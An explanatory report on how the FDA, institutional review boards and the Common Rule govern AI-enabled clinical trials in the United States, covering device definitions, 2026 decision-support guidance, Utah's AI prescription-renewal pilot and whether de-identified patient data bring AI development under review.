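# FDA and Institutional Review Board Oversight of AI-Enabled Clinical Trials in the United States

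## The FDA, the IRB and the AI-enabled trial

An AI-enabled trial is a clinical study that tests an AI system, or one in which an AI system affects participants' care, their selection or the outcomes researchers measure. Examples include a trial of software that looks for strokes on brain scans and a trial of a cancer drug in which an algorithm picks the patients. In the United States, such a study may need clearance from two bodies before the first participant enrols. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that regulates drugs, biological products and medical devices, including some software. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people to protect participants. Universities run more than half of these boards, and a few are businesses. Federal web pages since late September 2026 may say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI"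 because of an executive order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Where the authority comes from

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act restricts the distribution of medical products that the FDA has not cleared. This restriction alone would prevent the clinical trials needed to show that a product works, so the Act also provides for research permits. For a drug, the permit is an investigational new drug application (IND), under section 505(i). The sponsor, meaning the company or researcher who initiates the study, files the IND, which must be in effect before most studies of an unapproved drug begin. For a device, the permit is an investigational device exemption (IDE), under section 520(g).

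An IDE lets a sponsor lawfully ship a device for study that would otherwise need premarket approval, according to *Investigational Device Exemptions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It also lifts several other duties while the study runs, including registration and most of the manufacturing-quality rules, but the design and development rules stay in force where they apply. Those rules probably matter most for software, which involves a lot of design and little manufacturing.

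The device regulation is part 812 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 812). Part 50, on informed consent, and part 56, on IRBs, apply to both drug and device trials. These rules apply only if the study involves a product that the FDA regulates, and much health software is not regulated. The Congressional Research Service briefing *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency has authority only over software functions that meet the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from that definition, including some programs that give recommendations to clinicians.

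The other source of authority is the Common Rule, the federal research-protection policy at 45 CFR 46. It covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or support, regardless of the type of product studied. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, published it with 15 other departments and agencies in 1991, and they revised it heavily in 2017. Within HHS, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) oversees compliance for research that the department funds or carries out.

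A privately funded trial of a diagnostic algorithm can thus fall under the FDA's rules alone. If the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the same trial, both sets of rules apply. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that the agency's rules apply even without federal funding.

The two sets of rules are very similar, but a research office cannot treat them as one. For instance, an IRB must re-examine an FDA-regulated study at least once a year even if the study was low-risk enough for expedited review, whereas the Common Rule generally no longer requires this for such studies. The Cures Act required HHS to reconcile the two sets as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule to do so in September 2022 but had not finalised it by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects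 (Common Rule)* (2026).

### Who sits on an IRB

IRBs became a legal requirement after the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, many of them with syphilis, and did not offer penicillin to those who were ill after it had become the standard treatment. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the National Research Act of 1974 required institutions seeking federal health-research money to set up review boards, and in 1981 the FDA extended board review to research outside institutions, such as studies in doctors' private offices.

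An IRB can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Under 21 CFR 56.107 (eCFR, *Registration*), it must have at least five members, including one whose concerns are mainly scientific, one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific, and one with no tie to the institution. The same person may fill the last two roles. The FDA gives lawyers, clergy and ethicists as examples of nonscientists, and does not count nurses or pharmacists. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

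An IRB as a whole must have the professional competence to review the research it oversees. The rules don't require expertise in any specific field, so a board may review an AI-enabled trial without a statistician or software engineer among its members. It can invite an outside expert to help, but the expert cannot vote.

Whether the full board must review a study depends on whether the study exceeds *minimal risk*. A study is minimal risk if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. One experienced member may approve certain minimal-risk studies without a meeting, a procedure called expedited review, but only the full board can reject a study. Minimal risk is easy to confuse with *nonsignificant risk*, a term from device law that allows for more risk. A device study can go well beyond the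 risks of daily life and still lack the potential for serious harm that would make it a significant-risk study.

Independent IRBs, most of them commercial, review studies for a fee and have no affiliation with any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. GAO counted about 2,300 active IRBs in the United States in April 2021, of which only 2 per cent were independent, but these reviewed 48 per cent of the investigational drug research in the FDA's records that year, up from 25 per cent in 2012. The 2021 figure may overstate their usual share, because the pandemic had shut down much university research. The records also exclude devices, so they do not show how much AI research goes to commercial boards.

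Speed is part of the attraction of independent boards. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two affiliated boards reported about 18 weeks. Four boards are far too few to generalise from, but the experts GAO interviewed described the same pattern. Private equity firms have bought and merged many independent boards, producing two large companies, WCG and Advarra.

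Critics worry that a board that depends on review fees has a financial incentive to approve studies. GAO reported in 2009 that its undercover investigators had contacted three independent boards and that one had approved a protocol for a fictitious medical device. That board later closed. The result is old and the sample is tiny, but there is little better evidence in either direction. GAO found in 2023 that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well IRB review, by any type of board, protects participants.

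A trial at twenty hospitals could once have meant twenty IRB reviews. Since 2020, the Common Rule has required a single board for most federally funded studies that span several US institutions. The FDA proposed a similar requirement in 2022 but has not yet adopted it. In June 2026, it said it would continue with the rule as part of an HHS programme to speed up trials. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that hospitals would then have to decide who reviews local matters such as state law when the reviewing board is elsewhere.

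### Two approvals, and a third party who can refuse

When a trial needs both FDA and IRB approval, neither replaces the other. Under 21 CFR 812.35, a sponsor adding a hospital to a device trial under an investigational device exemption (IDE) may not start there until an IRB has approved the study, the FDA has received certification of that approval, and the FDA has approved the addition. The FDA may also refuse or withdraw an IDE if the sponsor broke a condition imposed by an IRB.

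FDA and IRB review overlap most on consent forms. In an IDE study, the FDA approves the form as part of the application, and if an IRB then makes substantive changes, the form has to go back to the FDA.

For many AI devices, though, the FDA receives no application. If a device study does not pose significant risk, the law treats it as already having an approved IDE, provided that an IRB approves the study and the sponsor meets a few other duties. The IRB decides whether the risk is significant based on a brief explanation from the sponsor, but the FDA can still require an application.

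Under 21 CFR 56.112 (eCFR, *Review by institution*), an institution's officials may refuse a study that an IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that an IRB has not approved. The Common Rule has a matching provision (Code of Federal Regulations, *Review by Institution*). A hospital might decline a sound AI trial because its records system cannot run the software, or because it has no staff to monitor the alerts.

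An IRB's refusal does not necessarily end a study. The FDA does not forbid the sponsor from taking it to another board, but it expects that board to receive the first one's written reasons.

A sponsor with permission to test an investigational device in a trial may not promote it, test-market it or claim that it is safe or effective for the use under study until the FDA approves it for commercial distribution. The sponsor may charge for the device, but only enough to recover costs. Marketing requires a separate submission, and most AI devices have gone through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices for marketing, the first of them in 1995. A new study of a marketed product still needs IRB approval if FDA regulations govern the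 study.

The table shows who decides what. Its entries on the FDA's powers over design, consent, sites and changes describe device trials that need an IDE.

| Matter | FDA | IRB | Sponsor or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product status | Applies the legal definitions of drug and device | May ask the FDA whether a study needs an IND or IDE | Sponsor makes the first judgement |
| Study risk | Can demand an IDE application | Decides whether a device study poses significant risk, and whether any study exceeds minimal risk | Sponsor explains why a device does not pose significant risk |
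| Scientific design | May refuse an unsound study | Weighs the risks to participants against the benefits | A university may add its own scientific committee |
| Consent | Approves the form | Approves the wording and can require more information | Sponsor often drafts the form |
| Local conditions | Approves each added site | Considers community attitudes, applicable law and the institution's commitments | Institution may refuse an approved study |
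| Changes | Approves most in advance; accepts notice of limited ones within five working days | Approves amendments in advance, except to remove an immediate hazard | Sponsor judges whether a change is limited enough for notice |
| Stopping | May withdraw approval | May withdraw approval | Sponsor may end the study |

### What the AI does in the trial

The FDA and the IRB both need to know what role the AI plays in a trial. It may be the intervention being tested. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, a guidance page for the agency's own researchers, gives the example of an image-analysis system that detects cancer on CT or MRI scans. If developers intend such software for diagnosis or treatment and the study is about the software, it may count as an investigational device.

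AI may instead be *a component of a drug trial*, where an algorithm chooses the participants, assigns them to groups, sets their doses or reads the scans that measure the result. The trial tests whether the drug works and may not test the algorithm, but an error by the algorithm can give a participant the wrong dose or make a useless drug look effective.

Or the AI may be *an administrative tool*, such as a program that transcribes interviews. Such a tool does not by itself make a trial AI-enabled, although an IRB may still want to know where the recordings go.

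Official and semi-official schemes classify the use of AI in research differently. NIH separates research about an AI system from research that merely uses an existing one, so an algorithm that assigns participants to groups falls in the same category as one that copies data out of medical records. The MRCT Center, a clinical-research policy centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, wrote its *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) with the commercial IRB WCG. The framework distinguishes AI that is an intervention from AI that helps to administer the research, and it classifies recruitment as administration.

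That classification seems hasty. Software that decides which patients hear about a trial shapes who takes part and whom the results describe, so it is not clerical in the way that appointment-reminder software is. The transcription program could also stop being clerical if researchers began using its transcripts to score participants' depression. A reviewer learns more by asking how a software error would affect a participant or the trial's results.

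A reviewer also needs to know whether the model will change during the trial. A *locked* model stays fixed while in use, so every participant should get the same version. An *adaptive* model changes as it receives new data, so a patient who enrols in month ten may get a noticeably different system from the one the IRB reviewed. Even with locked models, a developer can replace one version with another halfway through a study.

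The FDA designed its device rules to evaluate a product at a single point in time, expecting it to stay largely the same. An IDE sponsor must therefore describe in advance "each anticipated change in the device during the course of the investigation". A company testing a pacemaker can usually list these changes. The developer of an adaptive model can describe how the model will learn, and perhaps limit how much it may change, but cannot know in advance what it will have learned by the end of the trial.

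## Which AI studies fall under FDA rules, the Common Rule, both or neither

Which federal rules cover an AI study depends on whether the software is a medical device and whether the study is a clinical investigation of that device. It also depends on whether the study is research, meaning an attempt to produce knowledge that holds beyond the place where it happens, and whether federal funding or the institution's own policy makes the Common Rule apply. A study that falls outside one set of rules may still fall under the other, so NIH tells its researchers that a study needs IRB review if it meets either the Common Rule's definition or the FDA's.

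### Is the software a device?

Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The test is the same whether the software is a neural network or a spreadsheet formula. A language model sold for drafting letters is not a device, but it may become one if its maker sells it for diagnosing rashes.

A study's protocol is also evidence of purpose. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance*, a notice for researchers, advises them to look at a study's aims, participants and outcomes. Researchers who give a sleep tracker to healthy students to see whether they go to bed earlier are running a lifestyle study, but if they give the same tracker to cardiac patients to see whether it detects an irregular heartbeat, they are probably testing a device.

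The 21st Century Cures Act took five kinds of software out of the device definition. Four are fairly simple: administrative software such as billing and scheduling, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without any link to disease, electronic patient records, and software that stores, transfers or displays test results without interpreting them. The fifth is some clinical decision support (CDS), which gives clinicians information or recommendations. CDS software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

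1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
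4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion alone keeps much of the best-known medical AI under FDA authority, including software that analyses X-rays, pathology slides, heart tracings or gene sequences. The hard cases involve repeated measurements. The FDA's current guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classifies a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses five successive intervals between heartbeats is a device, even if it only flags a possible irregularity and recommends more tests.

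The third criterion covers only software that advises health professionals and leaves the decision to them. A health chatbot or other software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is therefore a device. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets the criterion, but an instruction to give a specific treatment does not.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for machine-learning software to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed. One of the agency's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The tool offers a list of options and the doctor has plenty of time to decide, but it is still a device because the developer has not told the doctor which parts of the patient's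 record the tool uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. Better documentation would fix the first two omissions. The last may be much harder to fix, because the developers of a large neural network often cannot explain an individual output.

Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, since a professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA says time pressure worsens *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is therefore a device even when it uses only ordinary medical records.

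### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) and its 2019 guidance on general wellness products without first inviting public comment. It reissued the CDS guidance on 29 January. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, describes the reissue as a minor correction that deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Neither guidance is legally binding, and the criteria in the statute have not changed.

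The biggest change to the FDA's policy on clinical decision support (CDS) software concerns tools that give a single answer. In 2022 the FDA considered a tool to be a device if it gave one specific output where it could have offered a list, or if it gave a patient's risk score for a disease. The agency now says that if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, it will exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning that the legal requirements still exist but the FDA does not intend to enforce them. It still considers such software to fail the third criterion.

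In one FDA example, a tool predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will not regulate that tool, but it would if the developer added genetic variants with no established relevance or if the tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a slide presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains that the genetic version fails the first and second criteria and the 24-hour version fails the fourth.

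*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a legal commentary (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), points out that the FDA has not said how far ahead a prediction must look to qualify. Another of the agency's examples gives a rough bound, since the FDA will leave alone a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A developer whose model predicts events over the next two weeks has little guidance.

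The other changes are smaller. The FDA no longer decides whether something is "medical information" mainly by asking whether clinicians commonly discuss it. It also accepts a more general summary of how an algorithm works, which helps companies with complex or proprietary models. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA did not explain how developers should judge when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revisions as a way to promote AI innovation, but the FDA barely discusses AI in the CDS guidance. According to Covington, the FDA does not say there how it will treat chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals.

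The wellness changes go further. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. The agency had earlier warned the company WHOOP that its blood-pressure wearable was a medical device because measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosis. It now allows non-invasive sensors that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or even blood glucose to count as wellness products, under several conditions. The maker may not claim to diagnose or manage a disease, offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device, or prompt specific clinical action. It also may not show values that mimic clinical ones unless it has validated them.

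A wellness product such as a wearable may suggest that a user see a professional, but it may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and they are probably right, because users won't know why they got the suggestion.

Some wellness products are not devices, and others are devices that the FDA does not oversee. By statute, an app that helps people relax and makes no reference to disease is not a device. An app that teaches breathing techniques and claims to help people live well with migraine may be one. The FDA says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices. That is convenient for companies, but an IRB's duties under FDA rules still depend on whether the product is a device.

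### Should regulators leave low-risk software alone?

Under the FDA's 2022 approach, Covington explains, a developer whose software found one right treatment seemed to need to add alternatives to avoid regulation, which made the software worse. Critics also argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. Gonzalez and Newberger consider the agency's past oversight of low-risk software too conservative at times. They report that large technology companies sold wellness products such as heart-rate monitors without FDA review, while smaller, more cautious companies asked the agency about similar products and learned that theirs were devices.

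The same two lawyers worry that the agency may now have put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score or a likely diagnosis can harm patients if nobody has validated it properly. The FDA cautions that a product's inclusion in the wellness policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

The FDA offers the same discretion to software that predicts heart attack risk and to another of its examples, software that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. The argument for leaving software alone seems much weaker for the risk score. A doctor can check the antibiotic recommendation against a guideline, but cannot check a 12 per cent risk of a heart attack by looking at the patient's weight and blood pressure, because the figure's accuracy can only be measured across many patients.

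### What enforcement discretion means for a study

If the FDA does not enforce device rules against a marketed product, its two guidances do not make clear whether researchers who test the product must still follow the rules for device studies. In the CDS guidance, the FDA defines its discretion broadly, as not enforcing requirements under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which seems to include those for investigational devices. But it also says that the guidance does not address which other requirements apply to device software. In the wellness guidance, the FDA gives an open-ended list of requirements that it will not enforce, such as registration, labelling and injury reports, but does not name the rules on IDEs, consent or IRBs.

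The more cautious reading is that a study of such software is still a device study, because enforcement discretion does not change what the product is. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can also withdraw that discretion. The discretion covers only particular uses, so it would not cover a study testing whether the cardiovascular tool above can predict heart attacks in the next 24 hours, even if the researchers had not changed the code.

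The cautious reading usually adds fairly little burden. Many studies of low-risk software would need IRB approval but no application to the FDA, because they qualify as nonsignificant risk or because an exemption applies. The researchers lose some time, but participants get an independent review. An IRB that takes the looser reading should at least record why, and ask the FDA if the product's status is unclear.

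### Is it an investigation, research or quality improvement?

Under 21 CFR 56.102, a clinical investigation is an experiment involving a regulated product and at least one human subject. It must also either require a prior submission to the FDA or produce results that the sponsor intends to submit to the agency or hold for its inspection. The device rules, at 21 CFR 812.3, define an investigation as research on one or more subjects to determine whether a device is safe or effective. Using a device on patients is therefore not enough by itself to make a study. Neither definition requires researchers to seek generalizable knowledge, so a company that tests a diagnostic algorithm at one hospital and never plans to publish may still be running a clinical investigation.

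The Common Rule, at 45 CFR 46.102, defines research by its purpose. A project counts if it is systematic and its design aims to produce or add to "generalizable knowledge". Research involves human subjects if the investigator gathers information by interacting or intervening with living people, or uses private information that identifies them. The FDA takes a broader view of patient data, so a study of records without names may still need review.

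Hospitals constantly change how they work and measure the results, which they call *quality improvement*. For example, a hospital might turn on a tool that lists guideline treatments for asthma, watch for a month to see whether its doctors use it, and then adjust the display to improve its own service. If it instead randomly assigned clinics to use the tool or not, to learn whether such tools reduce asthma attacks, it would be doing research. Most real projects fall somewhere between these two examples.

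OHRP holds that most quality improvement is not research. A plan to publish does not by itself make a project research, since people also publish accounts of non-research work. But a project may count as research if it introduces an untested intervention partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works. Many AI roll-outs fit that description, because a model that performed well elsewhere may be effectively untested on a new hospital's patients, and a sensible hospital will want to measure the results.

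The boundary between research and ordinary care can be awkward, as a dispute over an infection checklist shows. Researchers at Johns Hopkins worked with intensive care units in Michigan to introduce a checklist for preventing catheter infections, and tracked the infection rates. In 2007 OHRP concluded that the project was research and had needed proper IRB review. After an outcry, the office said in 2008 that hospitals could keep using the checklist as part of ordinary care, and that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Critics objected that hospitals could adopt the checklist freely as long as nobody studied it carefully. Hospitals using AI face the same incentive, because one that turns on a model without measuring its effects is less likely to need IRB review than one that sets up a good comparison.

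Calling a project quality improvement does not affect whether FDA rules apply. If a hospital builds its own sepsis alarm and tries it on patients to test whether it is safe and effective, the project may be a device investigation. A research office that asks only whether a project seeks generalizable knowledge will miss this possibility.

### The four combinations

The funding question comes last because it matters only for the Common Rule. The table gives an example of each outcome, assuming that no state law or institutional policy adds duties.

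| Rules that apply | Example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both | NIH funds a trial of a new sepsis alarm | The alarm is a device, the trial tests whether it works, and the money is federal |
| FDA only | A start-up pays private clinics to test software that classifies images of moles | The software analyses medical images, but no federal agency conducts or funds the study |
| Common Rule only | NIH funds a randomised study of whether a list of guideline asthma treatments changes what doctors prescribe | The tool meets all four CDS criteria, and the study is federally funded research |
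| Neither | A company randomly varies the advice in its own sleep-coaching app to see what helps people sleep | The app is lifestyle software, and the company pays for the study itself |

If a study falls under neither FDA rules nor the Common Rule, those rules don't require IRB review, informed consent or reports of harm, no matter how much the study might affect people. For example, a private hospital group could use its own money to randomly assign thousands of patients' doctors to different versions of a non-device CDS tool. The private funding would not reduce the risk to patients if the tool steered doctors towards worse treatments.

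The other common case that falls under neither set of rules is a roll-out that a hospital classifies as quality improvement. Federal funding for other research at the hospital may make no difference, because the Common Rule covers only research. The people who want to introduce the tool may also decide how to classify the project, which is a good reason for the research office or the IRB to decide instead, as happens at many hospitals.

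Other requirements cover some of the studies that fall under neither FDA rules nor the Common Rule. Many universities apply Common Rule standards to all their research on people, whoever pays for it. Maryland law requires anyone conducting research on people in the state to follow the federal protections, regardless of funding. Federal health-privacy rules also restrict how hospitals use patient records for research, but hospitals can use the same records for quality improvement as long as generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose. Journals often ask for evidence of ethics review, though this has little effect on a company that doesn't want to publish.

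### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot testing AI on patients in Utah, with the state's permission, is hard to place in the table. The software takes over part of a doctor's role in prescribing, and human review decreases in stages.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can relax state rules for a company for a limited time. It must work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. Despite the agreement's title, the parties signed it in October 2025, although the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) dates it to 6 January 2026.

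The AI may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The pilot was still in its first phase on 21 April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

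Staged review can catch rarer errors if physicians check more cases before it loosens. Suppose a physician in a pilot approved every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviewed the AI's prescribing decisions for the next 400 after they were issued. That would catch common errors but not rare ones. If the physician found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 patients with no serious mistakes, the limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent, which may well be low enough for acne cream but would be much less reassuring for a drug that can cause serious harm.

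Doctronic's pilot may be a study of a medical device, because the FDA regards software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and an AI that authorises a prescription does more than recommend one. In the first phase, though, a physician makes the final decision, so the company could argue that the AI is only advising a professional. That argument gets weaker in the second phase and fails in the third. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people would rather treat generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. Utah's approach is similar, since much of what it waived for Doctronic was professional-licensing rules.

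The pilot also looks much like research. The Department of Commerce calls each agreement "a controlled test", and the office collects data to report to the legislature. Doctronic's proposal describes "a trial program" to validate its AI. As evidence that the AI was ready, the company cited a study co-written by its chief executive. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of the study's 500 urgent-care consultations. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription for a chronic condition, which is presumably why the state wanted a test. Still, the Common Rule does not apply unless a federal agency conducts or supports the pilot.

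It is unclear whether the FDA or an IRB reviewed the Doctronic pilot. The Department of Commerce mentioned neither in its letter, but wrote that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and that practising specialists, public-health experts and regulators advise on its health care agreements. The Doctronic agreement leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

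The state does some of what an IRB would do. Doctronic must send monthly reports, including how often physicians agree with the AI, and must report complaints and any harm it learns about. The office can end the pilot at any time. Before the AI handles a renewal, the company must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain. The agreement's required disclosures omit the risks of the test and the alternatives to taking part, which federal research rules normally require researchers to disclose. The office's aims also include fostering innovation, whereas an IRB's job is to protect participants.

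In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board is only advisory, and the department refused, noting that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. One objection, quoted in Drug Topics (2026) that month, was that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. In May, the office considered in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. An IRB would probably have asked about that before the first patient took part.

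## When patient data alone bring an AI study under review

Researchers can build a medical AI system without meeting a patient, by training it on scans, test results and notes that hospitals collected during ordinary care, usually with the names removed. A company designing a pacemaker can do its early work on a lab bench, but a machine-learning developer needs a lot of human data from the start. A guest in an interview from CITI Program, which provides research-ethics training, explains that AI research may therefore involve human subjects earlier than other device research. Whether the patients behind the data count as human subjects depends on which rules apply.

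### Two definitions of a human subject

The Common Rule covers living people when researchers interact or intervene with them, or use their identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens. Information or a biospecimen is *identifiable* if the researcher knows or could readily work out whose it is.

Identifiability matters only when researchers don't interact with the people they study. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjects Research* (Pratt, 2025), a presentation by the head of UC San Diego's IRB office, gives the example of an anonymous survey of students' political opinions, which involves human subjects because the researchers interact with the students. A team that trains an algorithm on an existing de-identified dataset has no human subjects, because it doesn't interact with the people or know who they are.

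For device studies, the FDA defines a subject, at 21 CFR 812.3(p) in the eCFR, as a human who participates in an investigation, either as a control or as someone "on whom or on whose specimen an investigational device is used". The definition does not mention identity, so if a company tries out a new cancer test on leftover blood from unlabelled tubes, the people who gave the blood are subjects, even though nobody at the company could find out who they are. The FDA's definitions for drug studies and for research in general do not mention specimens.

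The Common Rule and HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, also have different standards for "de-identified" data, according to *AI FAQ* (Eto and Lifson, 2024), a set of answers from two Mayo Clinic staff members speaking for themselves. Dates can be identifiers under HIPAA, and AI researchers find it hard to do without them. When a research office is told that a dataset is de-identified, it should ask which standard was used.

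### The exemption for secondary research

The Common Rule often exempts studies from full IRB review even when they use identifiable data. The exemption at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4) covers *secondary research*, which uses information or specimens collected for another purpose. A study can qualify if the information is publicly available, if the researcher records it in a form that does not readily reveal anyone's identity, or if HIPAA already governs its use.

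Much AI development fits the exemption easily because developers seldom collect their own data. A researcher who opens named records and copies the scans without the names can use the second route. A hospital team that keeps the names may be able to use the HIPAA route. A team that receives the scans without names doesn't need the exemption, because its research involves no human subjects.

In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts that advised HHS, concluded that the Common Rule requires review of AI research using only patient data if the data are private and identifiable and no other federal privacy regime protects them, and not otherwise. The committee expected most studies that need review to count as minimal risk, which would allow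 expedited review and probably a waiver of consent. The main exception is research that collects new data, such as a study that gives people a wearable sensor to train a model on the readings. Those people are participants in the ordinary sense, so researchers would normally need their consent.

Pratt notes that FDA rules contain no equivalent exemption. A Common Rule exemption letter therefore does not settle whether FDA rules apply to a study.

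### Does "specimen" include data?

NIH tells its researchers that they need IRB review if they use machine learning on human data to detect people who might develop a disease, even if all the data are de-identified. This includes the training stage. NIH explains that FDA regulations treat the data as a human subject, "like biological specimens".

The regulation's definition of a subject does not mention data. The regulation does not define "specimen" either, but its definition of a noninvasive procedure refers to leftover samples of body fluids and tissues. On a plain reading, a CT scan is not a specimen.

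A better argument for NIH's position rests on the words "on whom". Software that reads a patient's scan in a live trial never touches the patient, yet nobody doubts that the patient is a subject. If using software on someone's scan counts as using it on that person, removing the name does not obviously change this. The FDA counts the person behind an unnamed blood sample as a subject, even though no result ever gets back to that person. The lack of a result is therefore a weak reason to say that the person behind an old, unnamed scan is not participating in the study.

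The FDA wrote in the preamble to its *Human Subject Protection; Acceptance of Data From Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2018) that it considers studies of human specimens, such as blood and tissue, to be clinical investigations, even when the specimens are de-identified leftovers. It reminded makers of laboratory tests of this in a letter, *Studies Using Leftover, Deidentified Human Specimens Require IRB Review* (2021). The requirement for IRB review covers data that support a marketing application, an IDE application or another submission to the agency. The letter does not mention scans or medical records.

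An older FDA policy further complicates NIH's analogy. In its *Guidance on Informed Consent for In Vitro Diagnostic Device Studies* (2006), FDA said that under certain conditions it would not object if researchers tested leftover specimens without the donors' consent. Nobody involved in the study, including the sponsor, may be able to link a specimen to a person, the researchers may not report results to the patient's doctor, and an IRB must still review the study. FDA reasoned that donors are often impossible to find and that the study adds no medical risk, because the specimen already exists and nobody uses the result in the donor's care.

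The same reasoning applies to old scans, but the policy covers only in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body. It also defines a leftover specimen as a remnant that would otherwise have been thrown away, and hospitals keep their scans. If NIH is right that data count like specimens, a developer using anonymous scans would face stricter rules than one using anonymous blood samples. The developer would need each patient's consent unless an IRB waived it, as FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) now allows for minimal-risk studies. FDA probably did not intend this result, which suggests that it was not thinking about data when it wrote the policy.

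NIH's reading also has a timing problem, because a device investigation has to test whether the device is safe or effective. A developer training a model is still making the device, and only starts to measure its effectiveness when validating it. Eto and Lifson agree with NIH that FDA rules cover de-identified data. But during early development, when the software has no defined use, they would probably not ask whether a project involves a device, and they would apply the device-study rules from validation onwards. They add that a project with a clear intended use has already left the early phase. A team that sets out to build a cancer detector arguably has such a use on the first day, so Eto and Lifson may be closer to NIH than they first appear.

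The broad reading has no obvious limit. When asked whether FDA rules cover tests on synthetic data that resemble clinical records, Eto and Lifson answered that it depends on whether the software is a device, and that synthetic data are not entirely fake because developers base them on real people's data. By that logic, a study could be a clinical investigation even if it had no identifiable participants and used no actual patient records.

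NIH's reading seems fairly strong when patient data are used to validate a model and weak when they are used to train one. NIH is advising its own researchers and does not speak for the FDA, so a developer who needs a firm answer has to ask the FDA about the specific study.

### What research institutions do

Northwestern University's *Guidance on Use of Investigational Medical Devices in Human Subjects Research* sides with NIH and counts de-identified data as human research when researchers use them in a clinical investigation. This guidance and an earlier post for PRIM&R, a professional association for people who work in research ethics, are two of the clearest statements of the broad view, and both come from Eto. According to the post, IRBs used to let AI projects through as software development, and many later issued exemptions improperly because researchers had presented the projects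 as secondary use of data. Eto advised boards to check the device rules "even if it's just data".

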